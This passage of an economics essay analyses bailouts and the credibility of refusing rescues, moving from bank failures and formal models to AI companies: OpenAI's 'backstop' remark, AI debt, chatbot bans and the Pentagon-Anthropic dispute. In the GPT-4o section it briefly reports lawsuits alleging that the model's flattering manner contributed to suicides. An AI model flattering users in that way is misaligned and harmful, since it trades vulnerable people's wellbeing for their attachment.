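Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders lost their money and its senior managers lost their jobs. Its depositors would have had no reason to run if they had been sure of protection. The authorities had not treated the bank as one whose failure would endanger the system, so they acted partly because they had changed their minds about L. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the bank had been careless because it expected its depositors to be protected. The protection is more likely to harm future behaviour, because large depositors now have less reason to check whether their bank is safe.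 Some still doubted that they would be protected, and customers kept withdrawing money from First Republic, another Californian bank, until it failed in May.

Credit Suisse was a harder test, because it had a resolution plan and plenty of loss-absorbing debt. A week after the American rescue, the Swiss authorities set the plan aside and arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, with a state guarantee for some of UBS's possible losses and public backing for emergency loans. Holders of one class of its debt lost about 16 billion Swiss francs, but most of the loss-absorbing debt was left untouched. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that using the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. The merger also made the next bank failure harder to handle, because Switzerland now has one very large bank instead of two that could take each other over.

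The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, concluded in *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-to-Fail Reforms* (2021) that large banks had become stronger and easier to resolve, but that obstacles remained and governments were still supporting some failing banks. Its *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) defended the approach after the two rescues and found that the Swiss authorities could have used their plan. It also accepted that banks outside the group of global giants can endanger the system when they fail. Both conclusions are reasonable, but a plan lowers L only to the extent that the officials who must use it believe it will work. The Swiss authorities had never tried theirs on a bank of that size, and the merger looked safer.

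### Helping before the entity can be careless

An enforcer that knows it will help in the end can sometimes do better by helping first. Stephen Coate analysed this in *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy* (1995). Suppose a person has 100 and a 10% chance of losing 60 in a fire. Full insurance costs 6, but if he has a fire while uninsured, his neighbours will top him up to 70. Insuring leaves him with 94 for certain, while not insuring leaves him with an average of 97 (100 nine times in ten and 70 otherwise). Unless he is very cautious, he does not insure, and his neighbours lose 3 on average.

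Giving him the money for insurance does not solve the problem, because he can keep the cash and still count on his neighbours. If the government gives him 6, his neighbours would then lose 2.4 on average, for a total cost to others of 8.4. If the government buys him the policy instead, the cost is 6 and nobody has to help after a fire. It could also make him buy the policy himself, which would cost others nothing. Neil Bruce and Michael Waldman made a related point in *Transfers in Kind* (1991). If a helper pays for something the recipient cannot spend, such as training, the recipient is less able to waste the help and come back for more.

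Compulsory insurance replaces the threat to withhold disaster aid, which nobody believes, with many smaller threats that people do believe. A government may be unable to leave a family homeless after a fire, but it can easily refuse a mortgage to a buyer without insurance. American evidence on floods suggests that this works only in part, since the number of policies did not fall after disaster grants but people bought less cover.

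Insurance also does little for people the entity might harm unless the policy covers them too. Dijkstra's condition for helping first is that the recipient's conduct affects only his own payoff. This holds fairly well for a policy on a factory's buildings, but a factory that may poison a river needs cover for its neighbours' losses, with a premium that rises if the factory is careless.

The small threats still have to be enforced while they are small. American coal companies must guarantee the cost of restoring the land before they mine it, but some states let large companies offer little more than their own promise to pay. When several of the largest neared bankruptcy in 2015, regulators could have demanded proper guarantees, but that might have closed the mines and left the land unrestored. Wyoming had waited until one of these companies, Alpha Natural Resources, was in trouble, and it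 settled for a claim of $61 million in place of guarantees of $411 million.

### Reputation and deliberate doubt

An enforcer that deals with many entities can refuse one rescue to make the others careful. In the first numerical example, refusing costs 70 more than rescuing, but the enforcer then saves an average of 5 on each later entity that expects a refusal. If future savings are not discounted, the enforcer recovers its loss once the refusal has convinced 14 later entities. A bank insurance fund or a ministry with hundreds of firms will deal with that many, but a government with three large firms in an industry may never do so.

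Rogoff warned that reputation is fragile even when conditions favour it. Whether people believe in an enforcer depends on what they think others believe, and it is always possible that a good reputation never develops. He thought simple rules would help, because the public can see at once when an enforcer has broken one. The American refusal to rescue states is simple in this way, because everyone can see whether Congress has paid a state's debts. Each refusal has also made the next one easier to expect.

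Central bankers have often preferred the opposite approach, which they call constructive ambiguity. They decline to say in advance which banks they would save, hoping that every bank will think it might be left to fail. Xavier Freixas gave this some support in *Optimal Bail Out Policy, Conditionality and Constructive Ambiguity* (1999). In his model, the central bank should consider rescue only for banks with certain amounts of uninsured debt, and should rescue only some of those. But it should always rescue a bank whose failure would do enough damage, so ambiguity helps least with the largest banks.

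A more basic objection is that an enforcer will leave its decision to chance only if it is equally well off either way, which in the first numerical example happens only when L is 30. When L is 100, it will rescue every time, so its silence is a bluff. Suppose entities think there is a 90% chance that the enforcer decides at random, refusing 60% of the time, and a 10% chance that it always rescues. They then put the chance of refusal at 54%, just enough to make them take care. After a single rescue, they are only 78% sure that it decides at random, so they lower their estimate of the chance of refusal to 47% and stop taking care.

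The helper's uncertainty may be more useful. Lagerlöf, in *Incomplete information in the samaritan's dilemma*, considers an altruist who does not know how much help the other person will need. A person who expects hard times has more reason to save, so saving becomes a sign of need, and someone who wants generous help later may save more to look needy. This offsets the usual temptation to save too little, and Lagerlöf finds that the dilemma almost vanishes. The argument holds only if the helper can see what the other person saves but not what he will earn. A regulator that has spent years inspecting a large bank knows more than that about its prospects, and a bank that wants to look needy has easier ways to do it than by being prudent.

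## When rescue is the better policy

Devices that make a refusal to rescue believable are useful only if the enforcer gains from being believed. A town's fire brigade saves careless householders as well as careful ones, and some people probably take less care as a result, but few would want the town to commit to letting houses burn.

In the first numerical example, rescue is better even ex ante once L exceeds 150. The boundary is 150 because carelessness makes failure five times as likely and a rescue costs 30. If carelessness only doubled the chance of failure, from 25% to 50%, the boundary would fall to 60. The less an entity's survival depends on its own conduct, the stronger the case for rescue. This result goes further than Marciano's claim that the Samaritan's outcome is efficient, because here the enforcer itself prefers a policy of rescue.

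### Good projects that take time

A lender that never gives a project a second round of funding deters poor projects, but it may also deter good ones that pay off slowly. Dewatripont and Maskin added such projects to their model. A capable manager can choose between a quick project with a modest profit and a slow one with a much larger profit, while other managers have only poor projects. After one period, a slow good project looks like a poor one, since both have produced nothing and need more money.

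Suppose a quick project costs 1 and returns 1.5, a slow good project costs 2 and returns 3, and a poor project costs 2 and returns 1.1. If the lender always makes the second payment, capable managers choose slow projects, which gain 1 each, and each poor project loses 0.9. If the lender never makes that payment, managers with poor projects stay away and capable ones choose quick projects, which gain 0.5 each. The table shows the average gain per manager, including those who stay away.

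| Share of managers who are capable | Lender always pays again | Lender never pays again |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Paying again is better once more than about 64% of managers are capable. These figures keep the return on poor projects fixed. In the full model, however, a bank supervises less if it expects most slow projects to be good. The figures also omit managers' personal gains from finishing a poor project, and counting those gains would favour paying again.

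A market may not reach the better arrangement. If every lender is too small to fund a project twice, a manager who asks for more time looks incompetent, so capable managers choose quick projects. A large bank entering this market would attract all the poor projects and only some of the quick ones, and would lose money. Lenders can therefore stay small even if nearly every manager is capable. If lenders are large from the start, capable managers choose slow projects, whose profits cover the losses on poor projects. Dewatripont and Maskin thought that American and British finance resembled the first pattern and German and Japanese finance the second, though they called their model highly stylised.

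Von Thadden (1995), in *Long-Term Contracts, Short-Term Investment and Monitoring*, also found that firms may avoid profitable long-term projects for fear that investors will pull out early. Investors can overcome this bias by monitoring the firm. The case against toughness is therefore strongest when lenders know little about the projects they fund. A lender that could tell good but slow projects from poor ones would gain by binding itself to stop only the poor ones.

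### How a ban on bailouts can cause runs

Banks make long loans but let customers withdraw at any time, so a customer may run on a bank simply because she expects others to. In *Bailouts and Financial Fragility* (2010; revised version published in a journal in 2016), Keister shows that banning bailouts can make such runs more likely.

In his model, some customers need their money early and the rest earn more by waiting. During a run, some who could have waited withdraw their money before the banks and the government notice. The government then has good reason to take money from public services and give it to the customers who are left. When banks expect this bailout, they promise too much to customers who withdraw early, because the bank with the least money left gets the largest bailout.

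Suppose a customer who joins a run gets 100, while one who waits gets 102 if there is a bailout and 90 if there isn't. With a bailout, she does better to wait whatever the others do. Under a ban, she runs if she thinks they will. But the ban also makes banks more cautious. If her bank cuts the amount it promises to people who leave early to 98, leaving 92 for those who wait, she still runs. If it promises 94 and leaves 96, she waits. A bank that thinks a crisis very unlikely has little reason to make the larger cut, since it would disappoint its customers in every normal year.

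Keister proves that if crises are rare enough, and the system is already open to runs when bailouts are allowed, banning bailouts does not make it safer and always lowers welfare. In his numerical example, a ban makes the system more stable only if the chance of a crisis is above about 3%, and raises welfare only if it is above about 3.5%. The example stops at 4.8%, because above that customers would withdraw early even if they expected no run.

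The best policy in the model is to allow bailouts and tax banks' short-term debt, so that each bank takes account of what that debt will cost others in a crisis. Keister accepts that such a tax would be hard to design and that banks might invent new kinds of debt to avoid it. His model also leaves out lobbying and political favours. Even so, he argues that banning bailouts is often a poor substitute for good regulation.

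The result holds only if the public should bear some of the risk of a crisis, because a bailout is then a form of insurance. V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe, whose work Keister contrasts with his own, studied an economy where bailouts have no such benefit and a believable ban would be ideal. Zaretski (2025), in *Optimal macroprudential policy with preemptive bailouts*, reports that they would limit firms' debts and tax their size if the government cannot make a ban believable. Both sides therefore support some regulation, but they disagree about whether a government that could keep its word should promise no bailouts.

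### Helping everybody or helping one firm

Bianchi (2016), in *Efficient Bailouts?*, weighs the benefits of bailouts against the extra risks that firms take when they expect to be rescued. In his model, firms that have borrowed heavily cannot raise enough money after a bad shock, so they invest less and hire fewer people. A bailout eases this shortage. Bianchi found that the extra risk-taking is limited if the government helps all firms, and only in a system-wide crisis, but that helping selected firms makes crises much more likely.

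Clement (2016), in *Bailouts Are Good(?)*, summarises Bianchi's results, which are based on American data from 1984 to 2014. In a crisis as large as the Great Recession, a bailout worth 1% of GDP raises GDP by 1.5% compared with no bailout. Broad bailouts alone raise welfare almost as much as the ideal policy, which also taxes debt.

Broad bailouts do little harm to incentives because one ordinary firm cannot cause a general crisis by borrowing more. However, its borrowing can still affect how much help it gets. Zaretski describes Bianchi's bailout as a proportional cut in debt repayments, so a firm with twice the debt gets twice the relief. But the firm gets this relief only in a crisis, and crises are rare.

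This result has two limits. First, firms might make the same bets so that they all fail together, a problem Acharya and Yorulmazer described among banks. Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole found a similar danger when governments help banks by lowering interest rates. Second, a very large bank cannot treat the chance of a general crisis as fixed, because its own failure might start one. Bianchi's model therefore supports broad help for many firms in a crisis, but gives little support for rescuing one very large firm.

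A government can sometimes save the banking system without saving the bank that did worst. *Let the Worst One Fail* (Philippon and Wang, 2021) proposes giving new capital to the banks that performed best and closing the worst or merging them into stronger ones. Suppose the banking system needs 10 more units of capital after a crash. If the government doesn't mind which bank holds the capital, it can give all 10 to the stronger of two banks, which then takes over the weaker one. The government doesn't have to carry out a painful threat, and each bank has a reason not to come last. The plan needs a surviving bank that can do the failed bank's work.

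Zaretski would also reward banks that survive. In his model, depositors lend to a bank only as long as its owners gain more from staying in business than from running off with the money. Promising future transfers to surviving banks, at the expense of new ones, makes staying in business more valuable and lets banks borrow more safely. Combined with taxes on loans or deposits, these transfers bring gains of up to 0.75% of consumption. The largest gains require a government that can bind itself in advance, so this policy also has a commitment problem.

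### Lending to a bank in trouble

Some people want central banks to refuse to help troubled banks so that others will be careful, while others fear that one failure will bring down sound banks too. In *Lombard Street* (1873), the journalist Walter Bagehot offered a rule that seems to address both concerns. In a panic, the central bank should lend freely at a high interest rate to anyone with good security. This should help a bank that is illiquid (short of cash) without saving one that is insolvent (its assets are worth less than its debts).

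The rule is hard to apply because a solvent bank that is short of cash can look the same as an insolvent one. Suppose a bank owes 90 and holds loans that will bring in 100 over time but only 80 if it has to sell them this week. A loan from the central bank saves it, and nobody loses. If the bank's loans will bring in only 85 over time, the same help lets some depositors withdraw all their money, and the central bank or the remaining creditors lose 5. Officials who think the loans are worth somewhere between 80 and 105 cannot tell which kind of bank they are dealing with, and they may have only a weekend to decide.

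Historical evidence favours those who stress incentives. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) studied most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 and found that simple figures from published accounts predict failures well. Runs were common before deposit insurance, but the banks that failed after runs were usually already weak. In *Bank Failures* (2026), a review of the evidence, they add that most of these banks were probably insolvent anyway, judging by how little their creditors recovered.

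This evidence makes it less likely that a failing bank is a sound one caught in a panic, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Records of failed banks leave out sound banks that survived because somebody lent to them, and hurried sales may explain part of the low recoveries. A run may also finish off a weak bank that could have recovered. American Banker's *Why do banks fail?* quotes a comment on the research that the most recent failures required both insolvency and a run. The article also describes how other banks and rich customers used to help banks they knew to be sound. If private lenders can still recognise a sound bank, it needs less public help.

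Whether a bank run begins with fear alone or with real losses also matters less for policy than the dispute over causes suggests. Keister and Narasiman (2016), in *Expectations vs. Fundamentals-driven Bank Runs*, compared the two and found that in both cases, whether to allow bailouts depends on the trade-off between insurance and incentives.

Protection from contagion can make banks more careful, as Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2019) show. Suppose a bank's future is worth 10 to its owners, and they can spend 2 to cut its chance of failing through its own mistakes from 40% to 10%. If other banks' failures would destroy it half the time regardless, the extra care is worth only 1.5 to the owners, so they don't pay for it. If the government protects the bank from other banks' failures, the care is worth 3 and they pay for it. But if the government also rescues the bank from its own mistakes and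 lets the owners keep 4, the care is worth only 1.8 and they stop. The argument holds when contagion is a serious danger and owners gain little from a rescue.

### The people who took no risk

Refusing help is also open to a moral objection, even when refusal has the lower total cost. An enforcer that lets an entity fail as a lesson to others makes particular people suffer to influence somebody else. In the first numerical example, every entity is careful if it believes that help will be refused, so any entity the enforcer then lets fail has been careful. Many of the people who suffer, such as a hospital's patients, a factory's workers or people who kept their wages in a bank that failed, will have made no risky choice.

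This resembles the objection to punishing an innocent person to deter crime. But a government that refuses a rescue only withholds help, and many people think the duty not to harm others is stricter than the duty to help them. This distinction matters less if the government encouraged people to depend on the entity, for example by licensing only one hospital in the district.

A defender of Buchanan can reply that a policy of rescue also has victims, though nobody can identify them in advance. With 100 entities and L at 100, if the entities believe they will be refused rescue, ten fail at a total cost of 1,000. Under a policy of rescue, 50 fail at a total cost of 1,500. A Samaritan who considers only the person in front of her ignores the 40 extra failures. Buchanan's argument for choosing penalties in advance also applies, since people who don't yet know whose hospital will fail might all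 agree to the rule with the lower total cost.

They might also reject it, because the 1,500 could be a small tax on millions of people, whereas the 1,000 would fall on ten towns that lose their hospitals. Cautious people buy fire insurance although it costs more on average than it pays out, and they might choose rescue for the same reason. Buchanan's reply is stronger when the extra failures do harm that no rescue can undo, such as when patients die before the government steps in.

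The enforcer can often avoid the choice by protecting people instead of the entity. It can insure small deposits, pay wages that a bankrupt firm owes, or keep a hospital open under new owners while the old ones lose their investment. This answers most of the objection and still gives the people who control the entity a reason to be careful. The objection still applies in full when nobody can separate the service from the organisation that runs it.

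### Telling a sound rescue from a broken promise

We can judge a rescue by asking whether the enforcer would have wanted a binding ban on it, given what the enforcer knew before the entity chose how to behave. Let M be the cost of a rescue, p₀ the chance of failure if the entity expects a refusal, and p₁ the chance if it expects a rescue. When an entity fails, there are three possibilities.

- If L is less than M, the rescue costs more than it saves even after the failure. The likely explanation is politics, corruption or a mistake.
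- If L lies between M and M × p₁/p₀, the rescue reflects time inconsistency. The enforcer would have gained from a believable ban.
- If L is greater than M × p₁/p₀, rescue is sound policy, and a ban would have made the enforcer worse off.

The ratio p₁/p₀ is 5 in the first numerical example. Dam and Koetter's estimates for German banks suggest a lower ratio, and so a narrower middle range, because a large rise in the expected chance of rescue made trouble only about 1.4 times as likely. Going from no hope of rescue to certainty would raise the ratio, but if it were 2, rescue would be sound policy whenever a failure cost more than twice as much as a rescue. The ratio leaves out any increase in the size of each loss, which would also raise M.

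A rescue can pass this test and still be too generous if the enforcer could have seen which entities took care, and then helped only those or fined the careless ones.

After a failure, officials have a reason to exaggerate L, so their earlier actions are better evidence. Deposit insurers publish their terms and charge banks for cover, as we would expect if they thought in advance that the protection was worthwhile. A government that helps after saying it never would is harder to interpret. It may have wanted to refuse and found that it couldn't, or it may have planned a rescue all along and hoped the denial would keep people careful.

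## What has happened when AI companies or services were at stake

In November 2025 a White House official promised that the US government would not bail out AI companies. By early December 2026 no leading AI company had tested that promise by going bankrupt or asking Washington for an emergency rescue, so the evidence on rescues is limited to what people have said and what companies owe. There is more evidence on sanctions, because several governments have banned an AI service or stopped using one.

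An AI company is a firm such as OpenAI, and an AI service is a product such as its chatbot ChatGPT. If a company goes bankrupt, a new owner can keep its service running, and a government can ban a service without closing the company.

### The backstop remark

On 5 November 2025, at a Wall Street Journal conference, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said she expected the federal government to provide a "backstop" for the financing of the company's data centres. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly", according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*. In a podcast interview released the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected AI to affect the economy so much that the government "ends up as the insurer of last resort." He was less clearly predicting a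 bailout, since such an insurer could compensate people harmed by AI without saving the company responsible.

Friar withdrew her remark within a day. She wrote that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", which was that government and business must both help to build up American industry. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." Quartz quotes him as reasoning that the United States had at least five companies building the most advanced models and that "if one fails, others will take its place." Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He added that the only loan guarantees OpenAI had discussed were for American chip factories. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)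 reports that unnamed officials also said on 7 November that a backstop was not being considered.

Later that month Sacks wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth, adding, "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards." Some readers took this as preparation for a rescue. He replied that he was "puzzled" anyone could read the post that way, according to *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026), an opinion article against bailouts in The American Prospect.

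Sacks's two statements can both be true. If OpenAI's customers could switch to a rival, its failure would do limited damage, while a collapse in investment across the industry could still cause a recession. The statements conflict only if one large failure would bring down the other companies too. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht doubts that the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's failure, because so many firms have deals with it and investors would lose confidence. If he is right, letting OpenAI fail would cause the reversal in investment that Sacks warned against.

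Neither statement is binding. Congress passed no law, and Sacks has since left his post. His argument about rivals is more useful than his promise because it is a claim about L, the cost of a failure, and other people can check it.

### What the expectation of a rescue is worth

Friar had explained that a backstop would lower the cost of financing and let a company borrow more against the same assets. A company can get some of this benefit without a formal guarantee if lenders think a rescue is likely.

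Suppose a lender can earn 4% safely. It thinks an AI company has a 10% chance of defaulting, in which case it would get back half of what it lent. To match the safe return on average, it must charge the company 10% interest. If it thinks the government would repay the loan in full, with interest, in half of all defaults, it needs to charge only about 6.8%. The company would then save roughly $3.2 billion a year on a debt of $100 billion, even though the government has not promised or paid anything.

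Leicht thinks this kind of advantage matters more to OpenAI than an actual bailout, which the company's reputation might not survive. The belief that OpenAI is too big to fail reassures investors and foreign governments considering deals with it, and discourages politicians from withdrawing favourable policies, such as those on data centre permits. He adds that Friar's remark damaged this advantage by making the idea explicit, which alarmed critics and led the administration to publicly rule out a rescue.

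In a letter to White House advisers that November, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that OpenAI might be trying to "entangle itself" with the government and the economy so that the government would have no choice but to pay. She pointed out that OpenAI had asked the White House for loan guarantees and tax credits as recently as 27 October. Such a plan would be a version of the "coercive deficiency" that Schelling described, in which an agency spends its money early so that nobody can refuse to give it more. But a company that needs enormous computing power and lacks the cash for it would sign many of the same deals even if it never expected a rescue. The deals raise L whatever the motive, so the government would later face the same difficulty.

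Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that Congress should not entertain a bailout if the AI bubble burst. Senator Ron Wyden left the possibility open, saying he would not sign off on help until there was "vigorous oversight". His position is closer to the conditional offer that Buchanan's active Samaritan would like to make. It could influence companies only if the oversight came before the crisis.

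### Whether AI companies resemble banks

Jason Furman, an economist who helped design the Obama administration's response to the 2008 crisis, said in December 2025 that OpenAI should "definitely not" get a rescue. Harikrishnan (2025) reports his reasons in *OpenAI's Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble*. In 2008, losses spread through the financial system because banks, money market funds and insurers all held mortgage securities they believed were safe. Furman saw no comparable way for an AI crash to cause a bank run. He compared AI to the dot-com boom, which ended in a shallow recession, and noted that technology shares make up a much smaller part of household wealth than housing did. Slower construction of data centres might contribute to a mild recession. Furman advises OpenAI part-time on labour issues, but an adviser trying to help the company get a rescue would be unlikely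 to argue that its failure would do little harm.

Debt is another difference. A November 2025 article on the website Mind Matters points out that some investment banks in 2008 held assets worth 40 times their own capital, so a 2.5% fall in the value of those assets would wipe out that capital. Most large technology companies had borrowed little and could survive if OpenAI failed to pay them.

The staff and equipment of a failed AI company would also remain useful. Semafor's *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* notes that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, almost all its employees said they would move to Microsoft. Leicht argues that other companies could take over data centres more easily than they could convert a car factory, and that many data centres are still only planned, so cancelling them would destroy little. In Dewatripont and Maskin's terms, liquidation would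 recover a lot, which makes a second payment less tempting.

*After the AI Crash* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that the economy relies too heavily on AI investment and that, because the financing is so opaque, a correction could look more like 2008 than like the dot-com crash. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* opposes any rescue but gives figures that support this worry. In March 2026 the eight most valuable American technology companies made up 36% of the S&P 500 share index, compared with 15% for the top eight at the peak of the dot-com boom. The stock market was worth more than 210% of GDP, up from 150% at that peak, and about 60% of Americans owned shares. A crash would therefore reduce spending by more households than in 2000, which weakens Furman's comparison.

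These figures still make a poor case for rescuing an AI company. If share prices fall because investors no longer believe that AI will earn enough, paying one company's debts will not restore their belief. A government deciding whether to rescue a company should count only the damage that the rescue would prevent. It could respond to a general fall in spending by cutting taxes or interest rates, which would help households and firms without rescuing any particular company.

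### What the debt figures measure

Borrowing has grown quickly since Furman spoke. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making stress in one area more likely to spread to others. It estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue over $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that those companies' debts and other commitments had passed $4 trillion.

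The $4 trillion includes leases, purchase contracts and guarantees as well as debt, and is not a forecast of losses. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the six companies the figure covers: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Most have large revenues from other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, are not on the list, though both are important customers of companies that are.

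Trouble at OpenAI could spread to other companies through its spending commitments. Sarah Myers West, who co-leads the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that OpenAI had promised to spend over $1 trillion with other AI firms and chipmakers, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, she calls some of the arrangements circular because the companies also invest in one another. For example, Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use Nvidia's chips.

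A supplier would lose much less than the face value of such a contract. Suppose a cloud company has agreed to sell an AI company 300 of computing over several years and has built data centres costing 60, which it could rent to other customers for 40. If the AI company fails, the supplier loses 20 and its expected profit. But if the supplier borrowed 50 to build the data centres, its lenders may be in trouble too. And if every AI company is cutting back at once, the data centres may be worth far less than 40.

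The figures that commentators cite most often are not always the ones that matter for a rescue.

| Fact | What it says about L |
|---|---|
| Investors valued OpenAI at $840 billion in March 2026 | Little. This measures size, and shareholders could lose it all while the service continued |
| The six cloud companies have over $4 trillion of debts and commitments | Only the part that would go unpaid counts, and nobody knows how large that is |
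| At least five American companies build leading models | Lowers L for any one of them, if customers can switch in time |
| Suppliers have borrowed to build for a few AI companies | Raises L, especially if several customers cut back together |
| Banks and other financial firms rely on the same AI providers | Raises L if a provider stops suddenly |

The last row describes a dependence that would exist even if the AI company had no debts. The Bank of England warned that shared technologies and providers are creating deeper connections across the financial system. If many banks run essential work on one company's models, the sudden end of that service could disrupt them. A government could keep the service running for a few months while banks moved to another provider, without having to rescue the company's shareholders.

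In the week before the report, companies in the Nasdaq share index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, and the Bank found only limited effects on other markets. This suggests that investors can lose a great deal on AI shares without causing a crisis. It does not show what would happen if a major borrower defaulted, and the Bank thought that a more severe shock might force investors to sell government bonds as well.

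### Calls to rule out a bailout

Several organisations want politicians to say in advance that they will not bail out AI companies. The AI Now Institute's *Make Clear There Will Be No Bailout for AI Firms That Fail* recommends that members of Congress state this clearly. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), from 20 November, asks Democrats to reject the use of public funds for a bailout under any circumstances. The Open Markets Institute argues that the industry is neither vital to the economy nor strategically important, that its collapse would not spread as a banking crisis does, and that other policies would deal with the consequences better than a bailout.

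Such statements would work mainly by making a rescue more politically damaging for the politicians who made them. The American Prospect article notes that Democrats who supported the bank bailout did worse in the 2010 elections, and Leicht thinks that AI's unpopularity would make a rescue a political liability. But voters also punish governments for recessions. Public promises are therefore most useful when L is only slightly larger than the cost of a rescue, and least useful in a crisis severe enough to make a government lose the next election.

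The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* also argues that a bailout has already begun, counting direct investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centres, help with exports and a $1 billion federal loan to reopen a nuclear plant that will supply Microsoft. By Kornai's narrower definition, a tax credit that every data centre receives softens budget constraints only if companies expect the government to raise the credit when they run short of money. The industry's critics still have reason to watch such programmes, because the government could use them to rescue a company instead of paying it directly. Government agencies could also rescue a supplier by buying more from it.

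Public ownership could make it harder for a government to refuse a rescue. News outlets reported in mid-2026 that OpenAI had offered the government a stake in the company. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) adds that Anthropic did not seem to have made such an offer. Furman had warned that a stake would imply a rescue if the company got into trouble. A government that owned 10% of a company worth $800 billion would lose $80 billion if the company failed, and officials would have to explain the loss. Kornai and his co-authors list both money already invested and fear of embarrassment among the motives for rescue.

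In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed a rescue that would not protect the owners. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* suggests that the government take over the two companies if they fail in the financial markets. National laboratories would develop the models, and public utilities would run the data centres. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and the government would bring researchers' pay into line with civil service pay.

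This resembles how regulators try to handle failed banks, by keeping the service running while shareholders lose their money. Shareholders who expected this treatment would have no more reason to take risks than if they expected bankruptcy. But Schneier and Sanders do not explain what would happen to the companies' lenders. If the government repaid the lenders in full, they would have little reason to lend carefully.

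Schneier and Sanders's case for saving the companies is also weaker than their case for public control. They call the companies "too valuable to let die", but they describe the leading models as near-interchangeable commodities and note that competitors only a few months behind give similar ones away. If that is so, most users would lose little when a company closed. The people who work there would be harder to replace, and many might leave if their pay fell sharply. The stronger argument is that publicly owned models would be more transparent and accountable to voters, which could be a reason for public ownership whether or not the companies fail.

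### Short bans on chatbots

Italy was the first Western country to ban ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, because it said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the authority published its conditions, and the service returned on 28 April after OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

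Some politicians criticised the ban, including a deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, who called it disproportionate. But the authority got much of what it had asked for, so OpenAI's compliance explains ChatGPT's return better than Italy's dependence on it does. ChatGPT was only four months old. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, and that more Italians began using tools that get around internet blocks. The authority could therefore keep the ban in place without doing much harm to the country, partly because determined users could evade it. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million over the same concerns, which punished the company without cutting off its users.

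Indonesia and Malaysia blocked another chatbot, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026 after people used it to make sexual images of real women without their consent. Here too, the company gave ground by promising stronger safeguards, and both governments then restored access by early February. Users who needed a chatbot in the meantime could turn to several others.

### The return of GPT-4o

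When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some described GPT-4o as a friend or companion. Altman promised within about a day to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so that week.

This was a product decision and involved no threat of punishment, but it shows that a fairly small number of attached users can make withdrawing a model costly. OpenAI could easily give way because it still had the model and needed only to keep running it, while refusing might have lost it subscribers.

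In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all, and it did so on 13 February despite further protests. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users' attachment had delayed the withdrawal by six months, during which most users moved to newer models. By then several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o's flattering manner had contributed to suicides. If they are right, the flattery that made some users so unwilling to lose the model was also part of what made it dangerous, and a regulator trying to ban it would have faced the strongest protests from the people most at risk.

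### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence so far on whether dependence protects an AI company. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department argued that a supplier must not restrict the lawful use of a critical capability. Anthropic replied that its exceptions were narrow and did not affect operational decisions. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) includes both sides' statements.

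On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed a six-month phase-out. Defense One's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026) notes that the Pentagon used Claude widely, on both classified and unclassified networks. Fortune (2026) attributes the Pentagon's extra time to Anthropic being one of the few AI companies permitted to work in classified settings. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and at first said that no military contractor could do any business with it. Officials later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts.

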